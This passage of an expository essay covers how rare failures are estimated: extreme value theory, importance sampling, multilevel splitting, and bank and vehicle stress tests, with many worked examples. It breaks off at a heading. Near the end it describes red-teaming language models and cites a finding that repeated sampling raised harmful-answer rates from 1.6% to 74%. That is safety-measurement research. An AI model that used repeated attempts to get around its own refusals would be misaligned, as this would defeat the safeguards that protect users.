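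*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was 22% at the engineers' rate (one in 100) and one in 4,000 at the managers' rate (one in 100,000), so the accident favoured the engineers' rate by about 900 to 1. *Columbia* broke up in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

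The shuttle also had near misses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before a seal failed on *Challenger*, and foam had broken off the fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing. People noticed these events without needing a longer record, but they disagreed about what the events meant. Feynman described how NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three when a seal had eroded by a third of its radius, because tests suggested that it would not fail until it had eroded by a full radius. He objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. A precursor analysis based on NASA's view would have given the eroded seals a low score.

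Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used their latest PRA to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. They put the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew at roughly one in ten for the first flights and about one in 90 for the last. The risk fell mainly in steps, after each accident forced NASA to fix its cause. The analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model, so the recalculation was not an independent test of it.

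If they were right, even the engineers had underestimated the risk in the early years by about a factor of ten. The flights could not have shown this, because the probability of exactly one loss in the first 25 flights was about 20% whether the risk was one in 100 per flight or one in ten.

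## Extrapolating from smaller events to larger ones

Tide gauges record many moderate storm surges and very few enormous ones. *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) notes that nuclear regulators want to know the sea level that has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year. No gauge has run for nearly that long, so engineers fit a curve to the larger surges on record and extend it to heights above any recorded. They take the curve from *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample.

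### Two limit theorems

The older theorem concerns *block maxima*, such as the hottest day of each year. Let *M* be the largest of *m* independent draws from the same distribution. If the distribution of *M*, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed form as *m* grows, that form is a *generalized extreme value* (GEV) distribution:

*P*(*M* ≤ *z*) ≈ exp{ −[1 + ξ(*z* − μ)/σ]<sup>−1/ξ</sup> }.

Here μ sets the position of the distribution, σ its spread and ξ its shape.

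The other theorem concerns *excesses*, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold *u*. Under the same conditions, the excesses approach a *generalized Pareto distribution* as the threshold rises:

*P*(*Y* > *u* + *x* | *Y* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*x*/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>.

The shape ξ is the same in both formulas, though σ generally differs. If ξ is zero, the second formula becomes *e*<sup>−*x*/σ</sup>. If ξ is positive, very large excesses are much more common than when ξ is zero. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ. Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, find that ξ is negative for temperature almost everywhere in a climate simulation, and close to zero, often slightly positive, for rainfall.

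The theorems hold for almost any distribution of everyday values, much as the central limit theorem does for averages. An analyst with enough data far out in the tail can study extreme heat without knowing how temperatures vary on ordinary days. Clarkson, Eastoe and Leeson (2022), in *The importance of context in extreme value analysis*, point out that both formulas are only approximations when data are finite. A higher threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer excesses to fit.

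The process also has to stay the same during the record and afterwards, and one observation must not depend too much on the next. A week-long heatwave can produce seven excesses that are really one event, so analysts often keep only the highest value in each cluster.

### Four shapes that fit the same record

Suppose an insurer receives one claim a year, on average, above some threshold, and σ is $1 million. The excess that claims should exceed only once in *T* years is

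*x*<sub>*T*</sub> = σ(*T*<sup>ξ</sup> − 1)/ξ,

or σ ln *T* if ξ is zero. In millions of dollars, this gives:

| Shape ξ | Once in 10 years | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years | Largest possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 15 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 50 | No limit |

The ten-year figures differ by less than a factor of two, and the 10,000-year figures by a factor of twelve. The probabilities differ even more. If the insurer assumes that ξ is zero and holds enough money for an excess of $9.2 million, it expects to run out once in 10,000 years. It will actually run out about once in 680 years if ξ is 0.1, about once in 83 years if ξ is 0.3, and never if ξ is −0.2.

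An ordinary record is too short to show which shape is right. With *n* excesses, the standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√*n*. If an insurer's true shape is zero, its 95% interval after 50 years would typically run from about −0.28 to 0.28, which includes −0.2 and 0.1 and almost reaches 0.3. An insurer would need about 830 years of data to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a shape of 0.1 from zero at the usual 5% significance level.

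Patel and Schneider examined the problem using a simulated ocean-covered planet. They combined data from different longitudes into a record of almost 13,000 years, split it into shorter records and fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to each. For daily rainfall at one latitude, the middle half of the estimates of the 1,000-year level spanned 28.6 mm with 10-year records, 12.8 mm with 30-year records and 6.8 mm with 100-year records. An estimate from a single record of 30 or even 50 years could easily be wrong by 20%.

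Estimates from short records also tend to put the upper limit on temperature too low, because short records seldom include values close to the true limit. In a more realistic climate model, this bias made estimates of the 100-year temperature up to 1.5°C too low in some places, and averaging many 10-year records did not remove it. *The effect of a short observational record* (Zeder, Sippel and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency to underestimate extreme heat, and that climate change has made the underestimation worse in recent decades.

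### The Dutch sea defences

The North Sea flood of February 1953 led the Netherlands to set protection standards by extrapolation. For the most densely populated areas in the west, the law came to specify a protection level of one in 10,000 per year. The coastal standards start from a "base level". *De basispeilen langs de Nederlandse kust*, a report from the national coastal institute RIKZ, defines this as a storm-flood level that the sea exceeds once in 10,000 years, or with a 1% chance per century.

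*Assessment of the still-water-level 1/10,000 years return values*, a later statistical study by the Dutch public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, re-estimated the base levels at five stations using water levels up to 2007. The previous major study had used data only up to 1985. At Hoek van Holland, near Rotterdam, the new estimate was 5.00 metres above the Dutch reference level, the same as the level already in force. The study found the differences small enough to recommend keeping the official levels.

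This suggests that the calculation is not very sensitive to a few new storms, but it is very weak evidence that the estimated probability is correct. Most of the data were the same both times, and 22 more years would probably contain no flood above the base level whether the true rate was once in 10,000 years (a 99.8% chance of no such flood) or once in 1,000 (97.8%).

The statistical uncertainty is also much larger than the stability of the official figure suggests. In 2004, Van den Brink and colleagues calculated a confidence interval of 2.9 to 6.5 metres for the once-in-10,000-years surge at Hoek van Holland. Even much smaller errors matter. Rijkswaterstaat's *Waterstanden Nederlandse kust en estuaria* reports that the authorities once set design levels on most of the northern coast 20 cm below the base level to save money, which made the chance of exceeding them about 2.5 times as high.

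According to the same history, the Delta Committee, which advised the government after 1953, did not allow in its original calculation for the rise in high water at Hoek van Holland during the period of its record. Its extrapolation wrongly assumed that the sea's behaviour was stable.

### A heatwave above the limit

In late June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke records by several degrees and killed hundreds of people. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. Averaged over the area, the hottest day reached 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C.

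They first fitted a GEV distribution to the annual maxima up to 2020, letting it shift upwards with global warming. The fitted distribution described those years very well. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, which implied an upper limit of 35.5°C, give or take 1.3°C. The heatwave was more than 4°C above that limit, so it was impossible under the fitted model.

Philip and colleagues then tried two other fits. One still left out the 2021 value but allowed only distributions whose upper limit was above it. It described the earlier years noticeably less well and gave a return period (the average time between such events) of at least 10,000 years. The other included 2021 as an ordinary data point and gave about 1,000 years, with a lower bound of 100 years. They chose the 1,000-year estimate but called none of the three approaches fully satisfying. Across these three defensible ways of using the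 2021 value, the estimated annual probability ranged from zero to about one in 1,000.

The heatwave is surprising partly because we are looking at the region where the record was broken. Philip and colleagues estimate that about 60 heatwaves of this size would fit on the world's land, so a once-in-1,000-years event for one region should happen somewhere about every 15 years. This makes the 1,000-year estimate easier to believe. It doesn't make the first fit more believable, because an event with a probability of zero should not happen anywhere.

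### Would a better fit have allowed for it?

Clarkson and colleagues repeated the test at 140 weather stations. At 41% of them, the 2021 maximum was above the limit estimated from earlier annual maxima. They then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to every day above a high threshold, which gave them at least 419 observations per station instead of 71. Under this fit, the 2021 maximum was possible at every station. Its longest return period was 559 years, and its return period was above ten years at only 8.3% of stations.

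That second result probably overstates how likely such temperatures are. At about a third of the stations, it implies a return period of ten years or less for a temperature higher than any in the previous 71 years, after adjustment for warming. An event that happens once in ten years on average has only about a one in 1,800 chance of not occurring in 71 years. The fit used far more data, but many of the extra observations were fairly ordinary hot days, and days in the same hot spell are not independent.

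Another approach borrows information from nearby stations. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, applied it to 438 stations in the American part of the region, using only data up to 2020 to fit their models. Risser (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, extended the test to 7,992 stations worldwide and 1,541 temperatures far above the usual annual maximum, all withheld from the fits. Both compared four models, each adding something to the one before:

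| Model | 2021 temperatures below the best estimate of the limit | Extreme temperatures worldwide "very likely" below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each station separately, with greenhouse gases | 62% | 16.2% |
| Adding drought, ocean conditions and similar factors | 72% | 11.8% |
| Adding similar climates at nearby stations | 90% | 93.9% |
| Adding heatwaves that hit many stations at once | 97% | 85.7% |

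Berkeley Lab's *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* concludes that the heatwave did not "break" statistical methods. The studies make a good case that many temperatures looked impossible because each station was fitted separately. But Zhang and colleagues designed their model after the heatwave. Without their measure of urban growth, 9.4% of stations would have exceeded the model's upper temperature limit, instead of 3.4%. Their drought index for 2021 averaged the whole summer and was calculated partly from that summer's temperatures, so nobody could have known it in May.

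Staying below the limit is also an easy test to pass. A model with no upper limit would pass at every station, and one with a very high limit would do almost as well. Passing shows only that the event's probability under the model was above zero, and that probability might be one in 100 or one in a billion.

In Risser's results, the simplest model ranked first on a standard measure of fit to the ordinary annual maxima, which included a penalty for complexity, but last on the log score for the withheld extremes. An analyst who used the first measure to choose a model would therefore have picked the one that performed worst on the extremes.

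Some engineers still rely on such limits. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of France's power grid, uses a fitted upper bound as its worst case because it "constitutes a hard limit". The bound is about 44°C for the past century and 52°C for the end of this century. Designing for 52°C may be sensible, but the Pacific Northwest heatwave is a reason not to treat it as a maximum.

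### A larger draw or a different process

The theorems describe larger events produced by the same process as the smaller ones. Philip and colleagues acknowledge that the heatwave may not have been such an event. It could have been very bad luck, or feedbacks that had never operated there before could have amplified the heat. If feedbacks did amplify it, the heatwave did not belong to the same population as earlier ones, and the method should not be expected to work.

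The evidence is mixed. Philip and colleagues found that the pattern of air pressure was fairly typical of hot summer days, and *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes familiar ingredients at exceptional strength. But Zhang and colleagues report that condensation over the Pacific had already heated the air before it reached the region, which set this heatwave apart from known cases. They also cite Bercos-Hickey and colleagues, who found that the GEV distribution fit poorly at many stations once the 2021 values were added. If some unknown process was at work, such events might be much more common than the fits imply. *Preliminary analysis concludes Pacific Northwest heat wave was a 1,000-year event…hopefully* raises the possibility that this was a once-in-50-years event.

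Extrapolation can fail badly when a second process also produces losses, as an invented example shows. Suppose an insurer covers companies against hacking and receives 100 claims a year above its threshold. Attacks on single companies cause 99.99% of these claims, and the amounts above the threshold follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million. Malicious software that spreads through many customers at once causes the other 0.01%, and the amounts above the threshold are also exponential, but with a mean of $100 million.

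After 20 years, the insurer has 2,000 claims, and there is an 82% chance that none came from the spreading software. If none did, the generalized Pareto distribution will typically fit well, with a shape parameter close to zero and a standard error of only 0.02. Under the fitted distribution, the chance that a claim exceeds the threshold by $20 million is about two in a billion, or once in nearly five million years. The true chance is about 40,000 times higher, at about 82 in a million, or once in 122 years.

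Even with ξ at the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.044, the estimate would be roughly 140 times too low. More years of ordinary claims would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the true value. A check of tail calibration would also miss the error, because every excess available to check came from the mild process.

The theorem is still true in this example, but it applies only once the threshold is more than about $9 million above the insurer's, where claims from the spreading software begin to outnumber the others. A 20-year record would most likely contain no claims that large, so the insurer cannot tell from its data that its threshold is too low.

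The record supports only a much weaker statement. None of the 2,000 claims came from a second process, so by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that such claims make up less than 0.15% of the total. That limit is correct, but it is 15 times the true share and doesn't indicate how large those claims would be.

### What defenders of extrapolation can do

Analysts who know about several mechanisms can model each separately. Clarkson and colleagues did this for surface temperatures on the Greenland ice sheet, where melting at about 0°C changes the shape of the upper tail and makes a generalized Pareto distribution unsuitable. They fitted one set of distributions for ice and another for meltwater, and the combination described the data well. This worked because they understood melting and had observations of it from many locations. At locations with no melt observations, they still gave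 melting a weight of at least 0.0005, a minimum they chose rather than estimated from the data.

Climate simulations can suggest mechanisms that are missing from local records. *Extreme winds and sea-surges in climate models* describes a second population of extreme storms, which form within a strong jet stream and bring extreme rain. In the simulations, greenhouse warming shifts the area where they occur from the North Atlantic towards Europe. A curve fitted to past surges on a European coast could miss these storms entirely. If the simulation has the physics right, an engineer can at least ask what surge they would cause.

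*Covariates*, measured conditions such as drought or greenhouse gas levels, help when a known mechanism varies in strength. If drought makes heatwaves hotter, a model that includes drought can give a higher probability of extreme heat in a dry year. But each covariate adds another quantity to estimate from the same few extremes, which is probably why adding them at single stations made Risser's worldwide results worse. Clarkson and colleagues also warn that the limit theorems justify extrapolating the tail, but not the effect of a covariate beyond the conditions on record. For example, no one has measured the effect of a drought worse than any before.

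Historical and geological evidence can extend the record. *Characterizing the deep uncertainties surrounding coastal flood hazard projections* (2018), a study of Norfolk, Virginia, includes a hurricane in 1749 that raised the sea by about 10 feet on parts of the coast, long before modern gauges. It gives the surge a return period of about 389 years. A surge with that return period has an even chance of happening at least once in 270 years, roughly the time since 1749, so the precise-looking figure could come from a single storm and the time since it happened. Still, a planner who knows about the storm will know that such a surge is possible.

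For the 2021 heatwave, Zhang and colleagues cite tree rings showing that the region's summer temperatures were unprecedented in the past thousand years. This suggests that the event was very rare in the old climate, but tree rings can't show how rare it is in the present one. Old evidence is most useful for dangers that existed long ago and left traces, such as floods, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. It is much less useful for new technology, including forecasts of rare language model behaviour, because no long record exists.

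## Simulating rare failures and searching for them

A new machine has no long record, but if engineers can simulate it, they can run as many trials as their computers allow. In plain *Monte Carlo simulation*, the computer randomly draws the uncertain conditions of each run, such as the weather or, for a car, the behaviour of other drivers, and counts the runs that end in failure. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the relative error after *N* runs is about 1/√(*Np*). When *p* is one in a million, reducing this error to 10% takes 100 million runs. At one run per second, a single computer would need more than three years.

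The great strength of plain simulation, as Beck and Zuev (2015) point out in *Rare Event Simulation*, is that its accuracy does not depend on how many uncertain conditions there are or on which combinations of them cause failure. Faster methods exist, but their accuracy depends partly on these factors.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

*Importance sampling* simulates from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweights the results to recover the true probability. Let *f*(*x*) be the realistic probability of conditions *x*, and *g*(*x*) their probability in the altered simulation. With both sums running over the conditions that cause failure,

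*p* = Σ *f*(*x*) = Σ *w*(*x*) *g*(*x*), where *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*).

The likelihood ratio *w*(*x*) is the weight of a run. If the altered simulation makes some failure 1,000 times as common, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by *N*. It is right on average as long as every possible failure has some chance of occurring under *g*. Its variance is

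(1/*N*) [ Σ *w*(*x*)<sup>2</sup> *g*(*x*) − *p*<sup>2</sup> ].

Suppose a self-driving truck crashes if its main sensor fails on an icy road. Sensor failure and ice each have a probability of one in 1,000 per trip and are independent, so the chance of a crash is one in a million. If an engineer makes each happen in half the simulated runs, a quarter of the runs will end in a crash, each with a weight of (0.001/0.5)<sup>2</sup>, or four in a million. The average over all runs is the correct one in a million. The relative error with *N* runs is √(3/*N*), so 300 runs bring it down to 10%, which took 100 million runs with plain simulation.

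The variance would be zero if the engineer simulated only failures, each as often as it really occurs relative to the others, so that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*p*. Every weight would then equal *p*, and a single run would give the exact answer. But choosing this *g* requires knowing *p* in advance, so engineers look for a distribution that resembles it, often by adjusting *g* after each batch of runs.

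### Reaching failure in steps

*Multilevel splitting* leaves the realistic distribution alone and estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If a run has to pass through levels *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and so on before it reaches failure at *L*<sub>6</sub>, then

*p* = *P*(*L*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*L*<sub>2</sub> | *L*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*L*<sub>6</sub> | *L*<sub>5</sub>).

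For the truck, a level might be the smallest gap to another vehicle. The engineer simulates 1,000 trips and keeps the 100 in which the truck came closest, which might be within 20 metres. The simulator restarts these runs from the moment the gap shrank to 20 metres, with new random events from then on, until there are 1,000 runs again. The closest 100 of those might come within 12 metres, and the process repeats until the level is a collision. If a tenth of the runs reach each new level and the sixth level is a collision, the estimated probability of a collision on a trip is one in a million.

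The squared relative error at each level is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. In the ideal case, the errors at different levels are independent, so the six squared errors add up to 0.054, and the square root gives a relative error of about 23%. The calculation takes 6,000 runs, while plain simulation would need about 18.5 million for the same accuracy.

In practice the error is larger, because runs that share an ancestor resemble each other. For subset simulation, a close relative of splitting, Beck and Zuev's formula gives an error of about 46% with typical settings and the same 6,000 runs. They calculate that for an event with a one-in-a-million probability, the method still needs about 800 times fewer runs than plain simulation.

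The advantage grows as failures get rarer. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) studies a version that chooses its levels as it runs. When the number of parallel copies, *n*, is large, the estimate's relative error approaches √(ln(1/*p*)/*n*), where *p* is the probability of failure. With 1,000 copies, the error is about 12% for a one-in-a-million failure and only 14% for a one-in-a-billion failure.

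### The crash nobody thought of

Suppose the truck also crashes if a tyre bursts just as the car in front brakes hard, which has a probability of four in a million. The true total is then five in a million. The engineer didn't think of this, so burst tyres are as rare in the altered simulation as in reality, and the chance of seeing such a crash in 300 runs is about one in 800. The engineer will almost certainly report one in a million, give or take 10%, which is a fifth of the true value. The reported error is small because it is calculated from the weights of the simulated crashes, which are all of the same kind.

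If a crash of the second kind did turn up, the estimate would be far too high. A run with a working sensor and a dry road has a weight of about four, because those ordinary conditions are less common in the altered simulation than in reality. One such crash in 300 runs would raise the estimate to about one in 75. Importance sampling is right on average here only because a very rare, enormous overestimate balances the usual underestimate.

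*Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent Markov chains* (Dupuis and Wang, 2005) gives an example of this where the true probability is known. A random process of 60 steps could fail by having an unusually low average, with a probability of 0.83%, or an unusually high one, with a probability of 2.44%, for a total of 3.27%. Dupuis and Wang aimed the sampler at the more likely failure and ran the calculation four times, with 10,000 runs each. Three estimates were between 2.41% and 2.48%, each with a reported standard error of 0.04%. The fourth was 16.71% with a standard error of 14.22%, almost entirely because of one run with a huge weight. Plain simulation with 10,000 runs did better than any of them.

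The error can be much worse for rarer events. In their model of two queues, the true probability of an overflow problem was 5.15 in a billion, but the same kind of sampler estimated it at 0.83 in a billion, with a standard error of 0.03.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain why such results look convincing. With too few runs, the sampler in effect estimates the probability of only the part of the failure region that it can reach, and that estimate may be accurate. The number of runs needed to reach the rest grows exponentially with the mismatch between the altered distribution and the true distribution of failures. Calculating that mismatch requires already knowing where the failures are.

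Splitting can miss failures too. If the truck can also crash by sliding off an empty road, an engineer who ranks runs by the gap to other vehicles may discard those runs at the first level. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) ran a similar step-by-step sampler 100 times on a problem with two failure regions. The estimates formed two clusters, depending on whether the sampler had found the more important region. An engineer who ran it only once would not know which cluster the estimate belonged to.

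### Checking for missed failures

One check is to use several altered distributions. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives an example with four equally likely failure regions. A sampler aimed at one region settles at a quarter of the true probability, while a mixture aimed at all four stays within 2% of the true value. However, building the mixture requires knowing about all four regions.

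Starting separate searches from different places requires less knowledge. Kinnear and DiazDelaO run these searches one at a time and keep each new search out of regions that earlier ones have explored. They test the conditions halfway between two failures, and if that halfway point is further from failure than both, they treat the two as belonging to separate regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) instead samples from heavy-tailed distributions, which reach further from the failures already found and are therefore more likely to find a third region that is easy to overlook.

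Engineers can also test importance sampling on a more common event, one that plain simulation can estimate. If the two methods agree on the chance of the truck coming within two metres of another vehicle, that is some evidence that importance sampling works for collisions. But the mix of causes can change as events get rarer. In the earlier insurance example, the spreading software caused nearly all the enormous claims but almost none of the ordinary ones.

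None of these checks proves that nothing is missing. If 300 altered runs contain no second kind of crash, the engineer can use the rule of three to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of altered runs would produce one. A run with such a crash could have a weight of up to four, so the crash's true probability could be as high as 4%. Plain simulation would have given a tighter upper limit of 1% if 300 runs had contained no such crash. The largest weight can never be below one, so without some knowledge of where unseen failures could be, importance sampling cannot rule them out faster than plain simulation.

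### Cars and aircraft

Testers of automated vehicles use these methods because ordinary driving, whether simulated or real, is nearly always uneventful. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator and a test of the planning software in Autoware, an open-source driving system. About 6,000 simulated episodes produced 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. A modest error in the simulator could reverse a finding that some other system was 20% safer than a human, but the simulator would have to overstate Autoware's crash rate roughly 2,000 times over to reverse the conclusion that it is less safe than a human.

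The test also gave the software perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so it left out every crash that starts with a car failing to detect something.

One way to check a traffic simulator is to compare the crash rate of its simulated human drivers with that of real drivers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The designers partly built in this close match. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), they give each simulated driver some probability of making a human error and relate those errors to observed crash frequencies, assuming that crashes increase in proportion to errors. The comparison also doesn't show how human drivers react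 to a car with nobody in it.

Not all studies include such checks. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes some studies for reporting failure rates without any evidence that the results reflect what happens on real roads.

Aviation engineers have used rare-event simulation for longer, to test systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They usually count near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how engineers use importance sampling to generate encounters more likely to end in a near mid-air collision.

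Engineers can then compare the rate of near collisions with and without the warning system. The ratio of the two rates is more reliable than either rate alone, because if the simulator generates twice as many dangerous encounters as occur in real airspace, both rates double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio still depends on how simulated pilots respond to warnings. A simulator whose pilots always obey them could not produce the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. The crew of one airliner received a warning to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, and the collision killed 71 people.

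### A precise answer from a wrong simulator

Importance sampling and splitting reduce *sampling error*, which comes from having a limited number of runs, but not *simulator error*, the difference between the simulator and the world.

In the truck example, the simulator treats sensor failure and ice as independent. If ice makes the sensor fail on one icy trip in ten, the two occur together once in 10,000 trips, 100 times as often as simulated. Increasing the number of runs from 300 to three million will cut the reported error from 10% to 0.1%, but the estimate will still be about 100 times too low.

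Rare-event methods also rely on the probabilities the simulator assigns to extreme events, which are the part of it that engineers know least about. Suppose a crash requires a measurement error of more than five standard deviations in one direction. If errors follow a normal distribution, this happens about once in 3.5 million measurements. If they follow a Student *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it happens about once in 1,500. Ordinary measurements would look fairly similar under both distributions, but importance sampling calculates its weights directly from the assumed probability of the extreme ones.

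Simulation is most useful where engineers know the physics and can measure the inputs, as with a building in a strong wind, and least useful where the outcome depends on what people do.

### Scenarios without probabilities

A *stress test* has the more modest aim of finding out how a system fares in a particular severe scenario. Bank supervisors specify a recession or market crash, calculate each bank's losses, and check whether the bank would have enough capital left. All seven banks passed the Bank of England's 2025 test, which used a scenario where UK output fell by 5%, unemployment rose to 8.5% and house prices fell by 28%.

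The scenario has no stated probability, and Brinley Codd and Gimber explain that this can be deliberate. They worry that people would put unwarranted faith in a "1-in-X" label, and note that the Bank has described its scenario simply as a coherent tail-risk scenario. The probability of the scenario would also differ from the probability of a bank failure, because the chance that the scenario's exact figures occur is practically zero and a bank can fail in many other ways.

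Two European tests show how much the result depends on the scenario. In July 2010, supervisors published results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, while Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011, a tougher Irish test found that Allied Irish needed another €13.3 billion and Bank of Ireland another €5.2 billion.

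In the European bank stress test of July 2011, Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, had a capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, more than twice the required 5%. By October it needed a government rescue, because it depended heavily on short-term borrowing and lenders were withdrawing. The test measured whether banks could absorb losses but didn't cover whether they could keep borrowing, so even a perfectly accurate calculation would not have revealed the danger.

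Most banks that passed these tests did not collapse, although governments and central banks supported many of them. The cases show that a large margin in one scenario is weak evidence of safety in a different kind of crisis, not that stress tests are useless. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 likewise kept short-term interest rates near zero. Actual rates rose by about 4.5 percentage points in a year, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after heavy losses on its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but passing that scenario would have given little assurance that it could withstand rising rates.

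Supervisors have since had to decide how much to tell banks about the tests in advance. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on its scenarios before each test. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the models. But banks could also adjust their portfolios to do well in the published scenario, and passing would then be weaker evidence about how they would do in other scenarios.

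### Starting from failure

A *reverse stress test* starts with the failure and works back to what could cause it. British regulators have required banks to do this since 2010. In 2026, the European Central Bank applied the idea to geopolitical risk, asking 110 banks which events could reduce their capital ratios by at least three percentage points. Each bank has to look for its own weaknesses instead of showing that it can survive a scenario someone else chose. A bank like Dexia could have identified its dependence on short-term lenders this way, if its managers were willing to consider it.

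Engineers can automate the search with adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. The program loses points for each unlikely disturbance and for every run that ends without a failure, so it learns to cause failures in the most likely way it can find. Aircraft collision avoidance was one of the method's first uses. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to ACAS X, the successor to the warning system that airliners carried at the time.

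Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle moves into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. They compared plain simulation with adaptive stress testing and with a second search method, based on a diffusion model (the kind of AI model behind many image generators):

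| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing found collisions very efficiently, but they tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion model found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and much more likely under the assumed noise. Warner and colleagues classed four of its nine collisions as unavoidable by braking and the other five as failures of the driving software.

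Both percentages come from runs in which a program had learned to choose the noise, so neither is a crash rate. Only the plain runs are direct evidence about the rate, and by the rule of three they show that it is below about 0.15% in this scenario. That limit applies only to the assumed noise. Warner and colleagues used a normal distribution meant to represent the worst sensor allowed, rather than measurements of real sensor errors. They argue that a sensor meeting the requirement should do at least as well, which is reasonable for the size of the errors but less convincing for their timing. The model draws a fresh error at each moment, and a smaller error that persists for several seconds could be more dangerous.

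### From a found failure to a probability

Finding a failure proves that one is possible, at least in the simulator. That is often all an engineer needs to know to fix something. But finding one failure doesn't show how likely failure is, even if the search also gives the probability of the exact sequence of events it found. Suppose a system fails if 100 coin tosses give at least 60 heads. Each failing sequence has a probability of about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, yet the system fails 2.8% of the time because there are so many such sequences.

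The number of failures found is not much help either, because it depends on how hard people looked and how they counted. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives an example of 52 test scenarios, only four of which were really distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. The runs in these searches are not random draws from realistic conditions, so the rule of three does not apply to them. The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one. If an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw, and the search would find such a flaw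 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 9%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 47%.

The same difficulty arises in *red-teaming*, where people or other AI models look for inputs that make an AI system behave badly. More searching can change the result greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. These researchers and others have also applied importance sampling and splitting to language models, where the true probabilities are sometimes known.

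Testers can estimate how many flaws a search has missed by comparing it with a second, independent search. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 25, and 10 are the same, the second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all flaws, there are about 50 in total. The teams found 35 between them, so about 15 remain undiscovered. But some flaws are easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

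Testers can also plant flaws and see how many the search finds. This measures the search directly, but only for the kinds of flaw they thought to plant.

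## Experiments in which the true probability is known

Researchers can check a method for estimating probabilities by trying it on a system whose true failure probability, the *ground truth*, they already know. They run the method without giving it this value, then compare its estimate with the ground truth. Testers check a search in a similar way when they plant flaws and see whether it finds them.

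Researchers can design a simulation whose true probability of failure they can calculate. If a simulated machine fails only when three independent faults coincide, and each fault has a probability of one in 10,000, the machine's probability of failure is exactly one in a trillion. Researchers can also run a system billions of times and count the failures, then allow the estimation method being tested only a tiny fraction of that number of runs. Counting works even for systems that nobody fully understands, such as language models, but only if failures are frequent enough to appear in the number of runs that researchers can carry out.

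### What a good test world needs

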